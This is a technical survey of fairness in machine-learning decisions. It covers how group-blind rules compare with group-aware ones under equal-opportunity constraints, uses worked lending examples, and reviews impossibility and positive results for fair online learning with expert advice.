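| Share of all applicants | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Chance of repaying, r | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Share of good borrowers who are in A (41% overall) | 71% | 50% | 29% |
| Group signal, g | 2.25 | 0.68 | −0.89 |
| Weight, φ = r × g | 0.45 | 0.41 | −0.80 |
| Effect on the gap of approving the whole band | +15.8 points | +12.3 points | −28.0 points |

Approving bands 2 and 3 leaves group A's true positive rate 15.8 points below group B's. A group-aware lender can close this gap by refusing more people from group B in band 2, where refusals reduce accuracy least. Refusing 59% of the group B applicants in that band raises B's false negatives from 40 to 146 out of 670, or 21.7%, the same rate as in A. Some of the people refused would have defaulted, so total errors rise by only 35, to 485 (24.3%).

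A blind lender can't do this. Refusing people in band 2 hurts A's good borrowers more than B's and widens the gap. Two options remain:

- Refuse people in band 3. Its 700 applicants include 630 good borrowers and 70 defaulters, so refusing them all would add 560 errors and move the gap by 28.0 points, about 20 errors per point.
- Approve people in band 1. Its 700 applicants include 140 good borrowers and 560 defaulters, so approving them all would add 420 errors and move the gap by 15.8 points, about 27 errors per point.

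Refusing people in band 3 adds fewer errors. To balance the +12.3 points from band 2, the lender has to refuse 56.25% of band 3, who are the strongest applicants in either group. It then refuses 201 of the 460 good borrowers in group A (100 from band 1 and 101 from band 3) and 293 of the 670 in group B (40 from band 1 and 253 from band 3), which is about 43.75% of each. This adds 315 errors, for a total of 765, or 38.3%.

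The formula gives the same answer. The multiplier λ is about −1, and the thresholds are 0.235 in band 1, 0.373 in band 2 and 0.90 in band 3. Band 1 is still below its threshold, band 2 is well above, and band 3 is exactly at its threshold, so a lottery decides there. For the group-aware rule, λ is only about −0.11. The size of λ is how much overall error rises for each point by which the lender narrows the gap, so closing one point adds about a full point of error for the blind lender and about a tenth of a point for the group-aware lender.

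Both of these rules equalize the groups by treating group B worse, and the blind rule treats group A worse too. A lender might want to close the gap without refusing anyone it used to approve, and this costs more:

| Rule | False negative rate in A | False negative rate in B | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 21.7% | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Group-aware, most accurate | 21.7% | 21.7% | 24.3% |
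| Group-aware, no new refusals | 6.0% | 6.0% | 33.4% |
| Blind, most accurate | 43.8% | 43.8% | 38.3% |
| Blind, no new refusals | 0% | 0% | 43.5% |

The last row shows the rule that approves everyone. The most accurate blind rule is only about five points better, and its false positive rates are still unequal (24% in A and 43% in B). In this example, the only blind rules that satisfy equalized odds approve the same share of every band, so they ignore the credit score.

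The increase in errors is so large because the lender knows only the band, which is a weak clue to the group. Suppose the lender also learns each applicant's postcode, that 90% of each group live in postcodes where their group is the majority, and that postcode is otherwise unrelated to repayment. The best blind rule then approves all of band 3 and everyone in band 2 from A's postcodes, and refuses 78% of band 2 from B's postcodes. The false negative rate in each group and the overall error rate are all 24.8%.

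Using postcode cuts the penalty for deciding without group labels from 14 points to about half a point, although it does not improve the estimate of who will repay. The one in ten members of group A who live in group B's postcodes can lose out, because the lender refuses 78% of those in band 2 but approves every band 2 member of A who lives elsewhere.

### Learning the rule from limited data

The calculation above assumes that the lender knows every probability exactly. For real data, Hou and Zhang also give a method that works on top of any existing model. The learner estimates r(x) and φ(x) on one part of the data. On a separate part, it raises λ from zero until the measured gap falls below the limit minus a safety margin. The margin is proportional to one over the square root of the sample size and doesn't depend on how the data are distributed. Hou and Zhang prove that the true gap then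 stays within the limit with a probability the user chooses, such as 95%, unless the limit is too small for the amount of data.

The margin in Hou and Zhang's proof is far too large to be practical. With their constants, certifying a gap of at most 10 points would take more than 50 million good borrowers in each group. They say they did not look for the smallest possible margin, and they use a much smaller one in their experiments. The experiments therefore test the method without the theorem's guarantee.

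They also prove a limit on what any method can achieve. Take any blind method that reliably keeps the gap below α in every population that meets their assumptions. In some of those populations, its error rate exceeds that of the best blind rule by an amount of the order of

λ × min(1/√N, α) + (λ × N^(−a/(2a+d)))^(1+γ) + ((1 + λ) × N^(−b/(2b+d)))^(1+γ)

Here λ is the size of the penalty, N is the number of cases and d is the number of features. The numbers a and b describe how smoothly the group probability and the chance of a positive outcome change with the features, and γ is larger when fewer people fall near the threshold. The middle term is the error from learning to infer the group, which a group-aware method doesn't have. With five features and a = 1, this error shrinks like N^(−1/7), so cutting it to a tenth takes ten million times as much data.

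The value of λ matters even more. It never exceeds 1 for a group-aware rule, but it can be as large as 1/α for a blind rule, so halving the permitted gap α can double it. If α is small enough relative to the amount of data, the extra error stops shrinking and no blind method predicts well in the worst populations. Hou and Zhang call this surprising because a smaller α leaves fewer rules to choose from, so one might expect the best one to be easier to find.

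Such worst cases are less alarming than they sound because they arise when the features reveal little about the group. φ(x) is then small, so the original gap can't have been large. In the case Hou and Zhang use to explain the result, it is just twice the permitted gap. A lender with a large gap loses more accuracy when, as in the credit bands, the features reveal enough about the group to create the gap but not enough to correct it without a substantial loss. More data does not reduce that loss.

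Their simulations show both kinds of loss. They generated two groups with five features, trained on 1,000 cases, chose λ using another 1,000, and repeated this 100 times. The table gives overall error rates, with the error rate of the best rule possible given full knowledge of the population in brackets.

| Permitted gap in true positive rates | Blind rule | Group-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 25.3% (21.7%) | 17.0% (15.5%) |
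| 14 points | 28.6% (23.5%) | 17.5% (15.7%) |
| 8 points | 31.2% (26.3%) | 18.3% (16.1%) |

As the limit fell from 20 points to 8, error rose by about 6 points for the blind rule and by just over 1 point for the group-aware rule. The blind rule already had much higher error at the 20-point limit, partly because knowing the group improves predictions.

Their method was also more reliable than two earlier ones. With a limit of 8 points, its gap exceeded 9.1 points in only one run out of twenty. The gaps of the other two methods exceeded 15.7 and 20.2 points just as often, even though their average gaps were close to the limit. Those methods made fewer errors overall, but by allowing larger gaps.

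On real data, blindness barely raised the error rate. Hou and Zhang used the Adult income data, as Liu and colleagues did, with sex as the group. The blind and group-aware rules both had error rates of about 15% at every limit on the gap between groups, from 10 points down to 4. Enforcing equal opportunity barely raised the error rate even for the group-aware rule, so there was little for blindness to make worse. The features also include marital status, which helps to reveal sex. However, the method missed its target. With a limit of 4 points, the blind rule's gap was at least 5.9 points in the worst 5% of runs, and the overshoot was similar at the other limits.

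### Numerical predictions and more than two outcomes

Blind rules also use the inferred group when they predict a number, such as a student's grade. Most of this work aims at demographic parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. This differs from equal error rates, but the blind rule works in much the same way. Divol and Gaucher (2026), in *Demographic Parity in Regression and Classification Within the Unawareness Framework*, found the most accurate blind prediction that satisfies demographic parity. For each person, it depends on the ordinary best estimate and a signed measure d of how strongly the features point to one group or the other.

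The method matches people who look like members of one group with people who look like members of the other and gives each matched pair a common prediction. If their best estimates are h₁ and h₂, it is

(|d₂| × h₁ + |d₁| × h₂) / (|d₁| + |d₂|)

Suppose a student with an estimated grade of 3.4 and d = 1.5 is matched with one who has an estimate of 3.0 and d = −0.5. Both get 3.1, so the first student, whose group is easier to guess, moves three times as far as the second. A third student with an estimate of 3.3, whose features give no clue to the group, keeps 3.3 and now ranks above the first.

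Divol and Gaucher also found that such a score can replace a whole family of yes-or-no rules, such as a lender's fair rules at different levels of strictness, exactly when the approved sets are nested, meaning that everyone approved under a stricter rule is also approved under a more lenient one. Otherwise, some people lose their approval when the lender relaxes its standards.

In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) used simulated data to test guessing each person's group and then applying a group-aware correction as if the guess were right. The gap between the groups remained. A wrong guess moves a person's prediction in the wrong direction, and the method ignores how uncertain each guess is.

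Their own method uses the uncertainty and allows partial parity. They tested it on two datasets, predicting first-year grades for 20,649 white and non-white law students and violent crime rates for 1,994 US communities grouped by majority race. On both, one version performed nearly as well as methods that use the group at decision time. It also matched or beat an earlier blind method from *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (Taturyan, Chzhen and Hebiri, 2024), which likewise relies on a predictor of the group.

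Generali Lince and colleagues point out that choosing how to measure partial parity is a moral choice. If the penalty grows with the distance between the groups' predictions, everyone's prediction moves part of the way toward parity. If it counts only the people whose predictions differ, some people's predictions become exactly equal and those at the extremes don't change. They compare the first outcome to egalitarianism and the second to the view that the goal is enough equality for most people.

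With more than two possible outcomes, such as several diagnoses, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, show that the best blind rule gives each outcome a score and chooses the highest. For demographic parity, the score of outcome i is

P(i | x) + sum over groups a of λ(i, a) × (1 − P(a | x) / P(a))

The correction disappears when the features give no information about the group, because P(a | x) then equals P(a). The result also covers equal opportunity and equalized odds and, unlike some earlier proofs, allows features with only a few values, like the credit bands.

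Most practical systems don't compute these formulas. They add a fairness penalty to ordinary training and replace the count of errors with a "surrogate" loss that a computer can minimize. Song and colleagues give exact conditions under which this leads to the best rule. The conditions involve the slopes of the accuracy loss and the fairness loss at the decision boundary, and the two losses have to be checked together because the result depends on how they interact. Versions of the common logistic, hinge and exponential losses can meet the conditions. A lender whose pair of losses fails them could end up with the wrong rule even with unlimited data.

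### The objection that the rule discriminates by proxy

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that if a rule adjusts decisions by group, it should do so openly. When the features determine the group exactly, a blind rule can reproduce any group-aware rule. They see no reason why the law should be less suspicious of the blind rule than of the group-aware one. When the features reveal the group only partly, a blind rule treats members of the same group differently according to irrelevant features.

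They illustrate this with 2,000 simulated job applicants. Past hiring depended only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. Women also had longer hair. They then trained a rule with a method by Zafar and colleagues that reduces the correlation between predictions and sex. The rule nearly equalized hiring rates by favoring long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and accepted some long-haired men with less experience.

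The next test used about 9,000 real applicants to a master's program in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so Lipton and colleagues created a bias by changing a quarter of the admitted women's records to rejections. Given one man and one woman, a model using the other features could tell which was which only 59% of the time. The constrained rule rejected 43 students whom the ordinary model would have admitted, including five women whose other features resembled those of the male applicants. Many of the students who gained were men who resembled the female applicants.

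They also compared the method to using a separate threshold for each group on five public datasets. The figures give the protected group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of the other group's, so 100% means the rates are equal.

| Data and groups | No constraint | Blind rule with constraint | Group thresholds, same accuracy as the blind rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 31% | 29% | 53% |
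| Bank marketing, by marital status | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default, by sex | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employees leaving, by marital status | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customers leaving, by marital status | 49% | 84% | 100% |

The blind method made things slightly worse on two datasets, and on the credit data its accuracy also fell from 82% to 74%. Lipton and colleagues attribute this partly to the method's approximations, so the table is better evidence about that method than about the best blind rule. They also prove that no blind rule can be more accurate than the best group-aware rule that selects the same share of each group. Their main results concern selection rates, and they say these don't directly apply to equal opportunity. Hou and Zhang's results and the credit-band calculation do concern equal opportunity, and they show the same pattern.

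Lipton and colleagues add that the method rewards designers for bad behavior, because they can improve the results by adding features that predict the group but not the outcome, as postcode did for the lender. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective (2020)* returns to the hair-length example and argues that using such a rule changes people's incentives and could make the original injustice worse.

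The reordering follows from the theorists' own formulas, and none of them denies it. They argue that the comparison with group-aware rules is often irrelevant. Hou and Zhang study the blind setting because regulations or contracts can make the group unavailable at decision time, and they cite the Supreme Court's ban on using race in college admissions. Divol and Gaucher likewise assume that the law forbids treating people differently by group. If group thresholds are not allowed, the choice is between a constrained blind rule and a blind rule with a larger gap.

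I think this answers the complaint about accuracy but not the one about individuals. If a blind rule is provably the best available, no other blind rule can reach the same parity with a smaller loss of accuracy, so a designer who wants to keep the strongest applicants has to give up some parity or more accuracy.

Lipton and colleagues themselves offer the defenders a legal argument, that training a rule for parity before anyone applies resembles designing a fair test in advance. This fits *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) better than changing results afterwards does. In that case, the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion exam for firefighters after seeing the results by race.

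### What is left of blindness

A rule trained this way still gives people with identical features the same decision, or the same odds if the decision is made by lottery, but its threshold depends on the probability that the applicant belongs to each group. The better the features reveal the group, the closer the rule comes to a group-aware one. This weakens the defense that blind rules do nearly as well as group-aware ones in practice. When a blind rule closes a large gap in error rates with almost no loss in performance, its features probably reveal who is in which group.

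An auditor can look for this without group labels by checking whether the lender refuses some applicants while approving others who are less likely to repay. An ordinary blind rule with one threshold never does so. The constrained rule in the credit-band example refuses more than half of the people with a 90% chance of repaying and approves everyone with a 60% chance. A group-aware rule with a threshold for each group can also approve a weaker applicant over a stronger one, but only when they belong to different groups.

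## Can a blind learner keep false negative rates equal when the data change over time?

No blind learner can guarantee equal false negative rates on changing data if it must also predict almost as well as the best rule available to it. Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues (2018), in *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice*, proved this for a case that looks easy, in which the two groups are equally large, half of each group is truly positive, and every rule the learner can use has the same error rates in both groups. The gap comes from the order in which people arrive, whereas in a fixed population it comes from differences between the groups or between the rules' effects on them.

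### The online setting

In online learning, a learner predicts cases one after another and learns each outcome after the prediction, with no assumption that the future resembles the past. Blum and colleagues study a learner that does not build its own rule. It has a fixed set of predictors, called experts, and decides how far to rely on each. An expert can be a trained model, a person or something as crude as "refuse everyone". Each round has four steps:

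1. A person arrives, with a group label.
2. The learner gives each expert a probability of being followed, based on what happened in earlier rounds.
3. An adversary chooses the person's true outcome.
4. The learner sees the outcome and what each expert predicted. Its loss for the round is the chance that it predicted wrongly.

The adversary is a mathematical device for proving guarantees that hold however the data change. It always knows the learner's method. An oblivious adversary fixes its plan in advance, while an adaptive one reacts to what has happened so far, including the learner's current probabilities.

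The learner sees every outcome, even for people it would have refused. A real lender has less information, so an impossibility result in this setting also applies to lenders.

Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single expert in hindsight. A no-regret learner's average regret per round tends to zero. The standard no-regret method, multiplicative weights, starts every expert at a weight of 1. In each round it picks an expert to follow with probability proportional to its weight, then multiplies every expert's weight by (1 − η) raised to the power of that expert's loss, where η is a small learning rate. With d experts and T rounds, its regret is of the order of √(T log d). Blum and colleagues set a weaker requirement based on approximate regret, which is the learner's loss minus (1 + ε) times an expert's loss, for a small ε. Their negative results therefore cover every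 no-regret learner and some others.

An expert is fair in isolation if its false negative rate is the same in every group on every sequence. A learner that combines such experts is α-fair in composition if the groups' expected false negative rates over the whole sequence differ by at most α. This must hold against every adversary that leaves each group with a number of positive cases that grows in proportion to the sequence length T.

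When the data do not change, a learner can easily achieve both low regret and fairness in composition. Blum and colleagues point out that it can identify the best expert in on the order of log d rounds and then follow it. That expert has equal rates in both groups, and the learner's early mistakes soon have little effect.

### A recession that hits one group

The first theorem uses two experts and a single change in the data. For example, suppose 8,000 people apply for loans, half from each group, in random order. In the first 4,000 applications, half of group A would repay but nobody in group B would, because a recession has hit that group hard. In the last 4,000, half of group A would still repay, and so would everyone in group B.

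The lender can use two rules. The refuse-all rule has a false negative rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in both groups. The scoring rule is wrong about each person with a probability of just over a quarter (1/4 + √ε), whatever the person's group or outcome. The figures below set ε to zero except to break ties. Each rule is fair when used alone, because its error rates are the same in both groups.

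| | First half, group A | First half, group B | Second half, group A | Second half, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Would default | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Rule that a blind no-regret learner follows | Refuse all | Refuse all | Scoring rule | Scoring rule |
| Good borrowers refused | 1,000 | 0 | 250 | 500 |
| Defaulters approved | 0 | 0 | 250 | 0 |

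In the first half, a quarter of all applicants would repay, so refusing everyone is wrong 25% of the time and the scoring rule slightly more often. If the learner relies on the scoring rule for more than a small share of the first half, the adversary makes everyone default in the second half. Refusing everyone then leads to no further mistakes, so the learner can never make up for its extra mistakes in the first half. A learner with vanishing regret must therefore favor refusing everyone in the first half, and the adversary never needs to make everyone default.

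In the second half, three quarters of applicants would repay, so refusing everyone is wrong 75% of the time, while the scoring rule is still wrong about 25% of the time. Because the two rules were nearly tied in the first half, the learner has no lead over the scoring rule to offset extra errors and has to switch to it almost at once.

Group A's good borrowers are spread evenly over the two halves. The learner refuses all of them in the first half and a quarter in the second, so group A's false negative rate is 62.5%. All of group B's good borrowers arrive in the second half, so group B's rate is 25%, which leaves a gap of 37.5 percentage points, or 3/8. Group A also has the higher false positive rate, 12.5% against zero. Blum and colleagues prove that for any α below 3/8, there is an ε for which every blind learner with vanishing approximate regret has a gap of at least α.

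Their definition of a group-unaware learner excludes all group labels, past and present, so it matches "blind throughout". But the proof uses only the fact that the learner's probabilities do not depend on the current applicant's group, so it also covers a learner that is blind only at decision time. Such a lender could count its past mistakes by group and see that it was refusing good borrowers in group A, but it would still have to keep using the refuse-all rule to keep its regret low.

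The learner's change of rule produces the whole gap. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that a fixed rule keeps its false negative and false positive rates when only the groups' base rates change, provided that people with the same group and outcome still have the same mix of features. In their example, a hospital model that satisfied equalized odds in 2019 still satisfies it in 2023 after disease rises in one group, as long as symptoms have not changed. In the lending story only group B's base rate changes, so a lender that kept either rule throughout, or any fixed mixture of the two, would have equal false negative rates. A learner that knew in advance which rule would do better in each half, and used it, would have the full gap of 3/8.

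### Using the group label

The trouble starts when group B's defaults drive decisions about group A, so a natural remedy is to run a separate learner for each group. Blum and colleagues do not analyze this remedy for the two-phase sequence, but the calculation is short. Suppose each learner follows whichever rule has made fewer mistakes in its own group so far.

At all times, half the applicants in group A would repay. The scoring rule errs on 25% of the group's applicants and refusing everyone errs on 50%, so this learner soon settles on the scoring rule and has a false negative rate of about 25%.

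In group B, refusing everyone makes no mistakes in the first half, while the scoring rule makes 500 in 2,000 cases. In the second half, refusing everyone is always wrong and the scoring rule is wrong a quarter of the time, so their total mistakes are equal after 667 more cases. The learner refuses all 667 of those good borrowers and a quarter of the other 1,333, so it wrongly refuses 1,000 of 2,000, or 50%.

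| Lender | False negative rate in A | False negative rate in B | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blind no-regret learner | 62.5% | 25% | 2,000 |
| A separate learner for each group | 25% | 50% | 2,000 |
| Scoring rule throughout | 25% | 25% | 2,000 |

The gap has reversed and shrunk from 37.5 points to 25. Separate learners do equalize the overall error rate on this sequence, at 25% in each group, and Blum and colleagues prove a positive result for that measure. A learner for group B that noticed the change immediately would also have a false negative rate of 25%, so a group-aware learner can close the gap on this sequence.

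The second theorem shows that no group-aware learner can close the gap on every sequence. Group A is now a minority that makes up a share b of the applicants, with b below 49%. The two experts are "refuse everyone" and "approve everyone", and the adversary is adaptive.

In the opening phase, which lasts 1/101 of the rounds, everyone in group B would default. When someone from group A applies, the adversary checks the probability the learner gives to "refuse everyone". If it is about 99% or more, the applicant would repay. Otherwise, the applicant would default. For the rest of the sequence, everyone in group B would repay and everyone in group A would default.

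The learner could try to avoid the trap by always giving "approve everyone" slightly more than 1%. Everyone in group A would then default, and the learner would incur at least 1% of a mistake each time. The adversary's other plan is to make everyone default forever if the learner reaches 99% in fewer than b × T/10,201 rounds. In that case, the learner's small losses add up to more than all the mistakes of "refuse everyone", and its regret does not vanish. A no-regret learner must therefore become almost certain about group A fairly often, and it is wrong each time, so group A's false negative rate is at least about 99%.

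In group B, the learner has to do about as well as "approve everyone", which limits how many good borrowers it can refuse. Blum and colleagues bound group B's false negative rate by 1/(2(1 − b)), which gives a gap of at least

0.99 − 0.5/(1 − b) = (0.49 − 0.99b)/(1 − b)

For a minority share of 25%, this is about 0.32. The bound is looser than it needs to be, because one step of the proof replaces b by its maximum of 0.49. Keeping b in that step limits group B's false negative rate to (b + 0.01)/(1 − b), and the forced gap grows:

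| Minority share b | Gap in the theorem | Gap when the proof keeps b |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43 points | 87 points |
| 25% | 32 points | 64 points |
| 40% | 16 points | 31 points |
| 48% | 3 points | 5 points |

The population in this construction is very strange. In a million applications with b at 25%, group A has 250,000 applicants. The proof guarantees that at least about 25 of them would repay, and at most about 2,475 could. In group B, 99% would repay. A 64-point gap between these groups could depend on how 25 people are treated. The standard for regret is also extreme, because a hedging learner can fail it with as few as ε × 25 excess mistakes per million cases.

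Blum and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are not the best possible. They state that the impossibility can't extend to two equally large groups in which half of group A is positive, and they leave open for which combinations of group size and base rate a group-aware learner can be fair in composition. Nobody seems to have answered this since. Two papers from 2021, *A Unified Approach to Fair Online Learning via Blackwell Approachability* and *Best-Case Lower Bounds in Online Learning*, developed the results on overall error rates instead. *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (Blum and Lykouris, 2019) replaced the goal of equal rates with good predictions in every group. It argues that a balance requirement can push a health system that lacks the data to treat a minority well into deliberately treating the majority worse. Later work, such as *Group-wise oracle-efficient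 algorithms for online multi-group learning* (Deng, Hsu and Liu, 2024), also aims for good predictions in every group.

### How much the first theorem shows

The theorem about blind learners is the more worrying of the two because its data are much more ordinary. The adversary is oblivious, the groups arrive at random, and the population changes once. In *Towards Reducing Biases in Combining Multiple Experts Online*, Sun, Ramírez Díaz and colleagues describe the impossibility as involving an adaptive adversary who can choose which individual arrives, but the result for blind learners doesn't require the adversary to adapt or to choose who arrives.

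The change is drastic, though, since group B goes from 0% to 100% creditworthy. If group B's base rate instead moves from 50% − x to 50% + x while group A's stays at 50%, and the scoring rule's error rate is set so that the two rules are again almost tied in the first half, the gap is x(1 + x)/2. A move from 20% to 80% gives 19.5 points, and a move from 40% to 60% gives 5.5 points. The gap also arises only if refusing everyone is competitive at first. If the scoring rule in the original example were wrong only 20% of the time, it would be the better rule in both halves, and the learner would follow it throughout, with no gap.

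Requiring vanishing regret matters a great deal here. In the lending story, a lender could have equal false negative rates by following the scoring rule in the first half, keeping it if group B recovers, and dropping it only if everyone starts to default. If everyone does start to default, the lender's regret is the margin by which the scoring rule was worse during the first half. The next table shows results for different values of that margin. The middle column gives the smallest long-run gap in false negative rates that a blind learner can have on this sequence if its average regret vanishes.

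| Margin of "refuse everyone" over the scoring rule in the first half | Smallest gap for a blind no-regret learner | Worst average regret of the lender that avoids the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 37.5 points | Almost none |
| 1 point | 36 points | 0.5 points |
| 5 points | 31 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 points | 24 points | 5 points |

The largest gaps on this sequence thus take the fewest extra mistakes to avoid. A lender that accepts five extra mistakes per 200 applications in the bad case can avoid a gap of 31 points. I think the theorem still matters, because systems that automatically minimize their recent error rate will not give up even a little accuracy to avoid a gap. But a designer who cares about the gap can reduce it.

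Low regret is a debatable goal when the data change. According to *Dynamic Environment Responsive Online Meta-Learning with Fairness Awareness* (2024), the best fixed model may do badly in a changing environment, so matching it is no sign of good performance. But a blind learner that instead tracks the best rule in each period switches rules faster and has the full gap in false negative rates. A learner can keep the rates equal by ignoring regret, but it then predicts badly. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024) notes that, under a standard that compares similar individuals, a constant predictor never violates fairness, but its regret grows in proportion to the number of cases. The paper leaves open how much unfairness is unavoidable at a given level of regret.

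The theorem concerns the long run. With the constants in its proof, multiplicative weights would need roughly 30 billion cases before the proof guaranteed a 30-point gap between the groups' false negative rates. A direct calculation shows a gap of 27 points with only 100,000 applicants. If the scoring rule is wrong 30% of the time and the learning rate is the usual √(ln 2 / T), about 0.0026, multiplicative weights has a false negative rate of 65% in group A and 38% in group B. It makes only about 260 more mistakes than the scoring rule, or 0.3% of cases, so an audit of its accuracy would find it almost as good as the rule.

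Blum and colleagues compare expected false negative rates, averaged over random sequences. A learner that flipped a coin to decide which group to favor could have equal expected rates, and so count as fair under their definition, despite a large gap in every run. This lenient definition makes their negative results stronger, because the average size of the gap in actual runs is at least as large as the gap between the expected rates.

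The assumption that every expert is fair in isolation also strengthens the impossibility results, since a learner with biased experts has a harder task. In the reviews that NIPS (a leading machine learning conference, since renamed NeurIPS) published with the paper in 2018, the reviewers accepted this assumption for the impossibility results, though one found it too strong for the positive results to be useful. Another complained that the paper gives no real example that fits the setting, and a third wanted experiments on real data. These complaints are fair, because the theorems prove that a gap can occur but not how often a deployed learner meets a sequence that causes one.

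It is also debatable whether the gap is unfair to anyone. Good borrowers who apply in the same half of the sequence face the same odds whatever their group, and the totals differ only because group A's good borrowers applied in bad times as well as good ones. Someone who thinks fairness means holding everyone to the same standard might see nothing wrong. But group A had no recession, and the lender refused group A's good borrowers because group B's applicants were defaulting. A lender that looked only at group A's record would have used the scoring rule from the start and made a third fewer mistakes on that group.

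### Positive results for unchanging data

Several methods control error gaps while learning online, but all of them assume that cases keep coming from one distribution. The algorithm in *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback* (2019) keeps false positive rates approximately equal in every round, which is stricter than requiring equality over the whole sequence. It receives outcomes only for people it marks positive, as a lender does. Its tolerance for unequal rates must be slightly looser than that of the rules it is compared with. No algorithm can learn much under exactly the same tolerance, because the fairness of a useful rule can only be estimated.

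Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, choose one classifier at a time from a set. They score each classifier by its accuracy, minus λ times its gap between groups, minus the cost of using it. The designer sets λ, and the gap can be in false negative rates. The method, Thompson sampling, uses the data so far to draw a plausible value for each unknown rate, then picks the classifier that would be best if those values were true. It records group labels to estimate the gaps, but its choice does not depend on the current person's group. The part of its regret bound that comes from fairness grows with λ divided by the square root of the smaller group's share. This part roughly triples if that group shrinks from half of all cases to 5%. For false negative rates, the scarcity of positive cases matters too.

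*Towards Reducing Biases in Combining Multiple Experts Online* (Sun, Ramirez and colleagues, 2019) presents G-FORCE, the closest counterpart to the work of Blum and colleagues. G-FORCE is group-aware and runs four copies of multiplicative weights, one for each combination of group and true outcome. When a person from group A arrives, the outcome is still unknown, so G-FORCE picks at random between group A's "positive" and "negative" copies and follows an expert according to that copy's weights. Once the outcome is known, it updates only the copy that matches. Picking the wrong copy reduces accuracy somewhat, and G-FORCE sets the probabilities of picking each copy so that this loss is as equal as possible across the groups.

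Sun and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting gap in false negative rates. It is the size of

(1 + η − γ) × (the best expert's false negative rate) + (1 + η) × (the experts' own gap) + Q

where γ = ln(1 − η)/ln(1 − η(1 + η)), and Q is the difference between the groups in the average cost of picking the wrong copy. G-FORCE tries to make Q zero by solving a set of linear equations. These may have no solution, in which case it gets as close as it can. With the learning rate in the experiments, 0.35, the first factor is 0.68. Even with perfectly fair experts and Q at zero, a best expert that misses 25% of positives leaves room for a gap of 17 points. A rate of 0.01 cuts the factor to 0.02, at the price of slower learning.

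Their simulations drop the assumption of fair experts. They use four experts, each always right on one combination of group and outcome and right half the time on the other three. Group A makes up 90% of cases, and 70% of its members are positive. The table gives the gap in false negative rates, averaged over 100 runs of 10,000 cases.

| Positive share of group B | Single blind learner | One learner per group | G-FORCE |
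|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47 points | 51 points | 30 points |
| 30% | 49 points | 49 points | 19 points |
| 50% | 49 points | 30 points | 11 points |
| 60% | 50 points | 2 points | 5 points |

The blind learner follows the expert that is perfect on group A's positives, the largest category, but that expert misses half of group B's positives. A separate learner for group B helps only when most of group B is positive too. Otherwise, that learner follows the expert that is perfect on group B's negatives, and the gap in false negative rates stays near 50 points. So when the experts are biased, a blind learner can have a large gap even if the data never change, and using the group label alone may not remove it.

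On real data the improvement was smaller. Sun and colleagues trained five standard classifiers on 70% of each dataset and presented the remaining people one by one in random order. On the Adult income data, the gap in false negative rates was 17 points with one learner per group and 8 points with G-FORCE. The gap fell from 27 points to 25 on the COMPAS data and from 21 to 18 on a German credit dataset, where the difference is within the variation between runs. Average regret stayed at about 0.01 or below. These results are consistent with the impossibility for changing data, because random order removes the timing that the two-phase sequence depends on. Sun and colleagues suggest that a user could adapt G-FORCE to a shifting population by changing the relative importance of fairness and regret over time, but their bounds do not cover that case.

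## Can a blind learner keep overall error rates equal when the data change?

A blind learner generally can't keep overall error rates equal when the data change. A learner that sees the group label can, though it can't guarantee equal false negative rates. Blum and colleagues proved that if every expert has the same overall error rate in each group, running a separate copy of multiplicative weights, a standard online method, for each group keeps the groups' error rates as close as the designer likes. The proof relies on an odd property of multiplicative weights, that it does about as well as the best expert and no better.

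### Why multiplicative weights matches the best expert

Multiplicative weights picks an expert to follow at random, with probability proportional to the expert's weight. Each mistake an expert makes cuts its weight by a fraction η, the learning rate. If η is 0.1, an expert with 22 more mistakes than another has less than a tenth of the other's weight.

In *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012) describe how researchers in machine learning, optimization and game theory independently developed the method. They also explain that a learner that always sides with the weighted majority can make about twice as many mistakes as the best expert, and that choosing at random according to the weights removes this factor of two.

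Both halves of the property follow from the total weight of all d experts. If the learner has a chance q of being wrong on some case, the experts that get the case wrong hold a share q of the weight and lose a share η of it. The total therefore falls by a share η × q. The total also includes the best expert's own weight, so

(1 − η)^(best expert's loss) ≤ total weight ≤ d × e^(−η × learner's loss)

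Taking logarithms gives, for η below one half,

learner's loss ≤ (1 + η) × best expert's loss + ln(d)/η

The last term is the loss from finding out which expert is best. With two experts, it is about 7 mistakes if η is 0.1 and about 69 if η is 0.01. Apart from this term, the learner's extra loss is at most 10% of the best expert's loss if η is 0.1, and at most 1% if η is 0.01, where it learns more slowly.

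For the other half, no expert weighs more than the best one, so the total is at most d times the best expert's weight. The total also can't shrink faster than it would if every expert had exactly the learner's loss, because 1 − ηq is never smaller than (1 − η)^q. Hence

d × (1 − η)^(learner's loss) ≤ total weight ≤ d × (1 − η)^(best expert's loss)

and the learner's loss is at least the best expert's. Blum and colleagues proved a slightly weaker version, in which the learner's loss is at least (1 − 4η) times the best expert's. *Best-Case Lower Bounds in Online Learning* points out that with a constant learning rate the regret is never negative.

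### A separate learner for each group

Suppose every expert has the same overall error rate in group A as in group B. The best expert for A is then also the best for B, with the same error rate in both. If one copy of multiplicative weights sees only A's cases and another sees only B's, both end up close to that rate. This relies on multiplicative weights doing not much better than the best expert, as well as not much worse. Otherwise, one group's copy could beat the best expert while the other's did not. The result holds for any order of cases and groups, and for any loss between 0 and 1.

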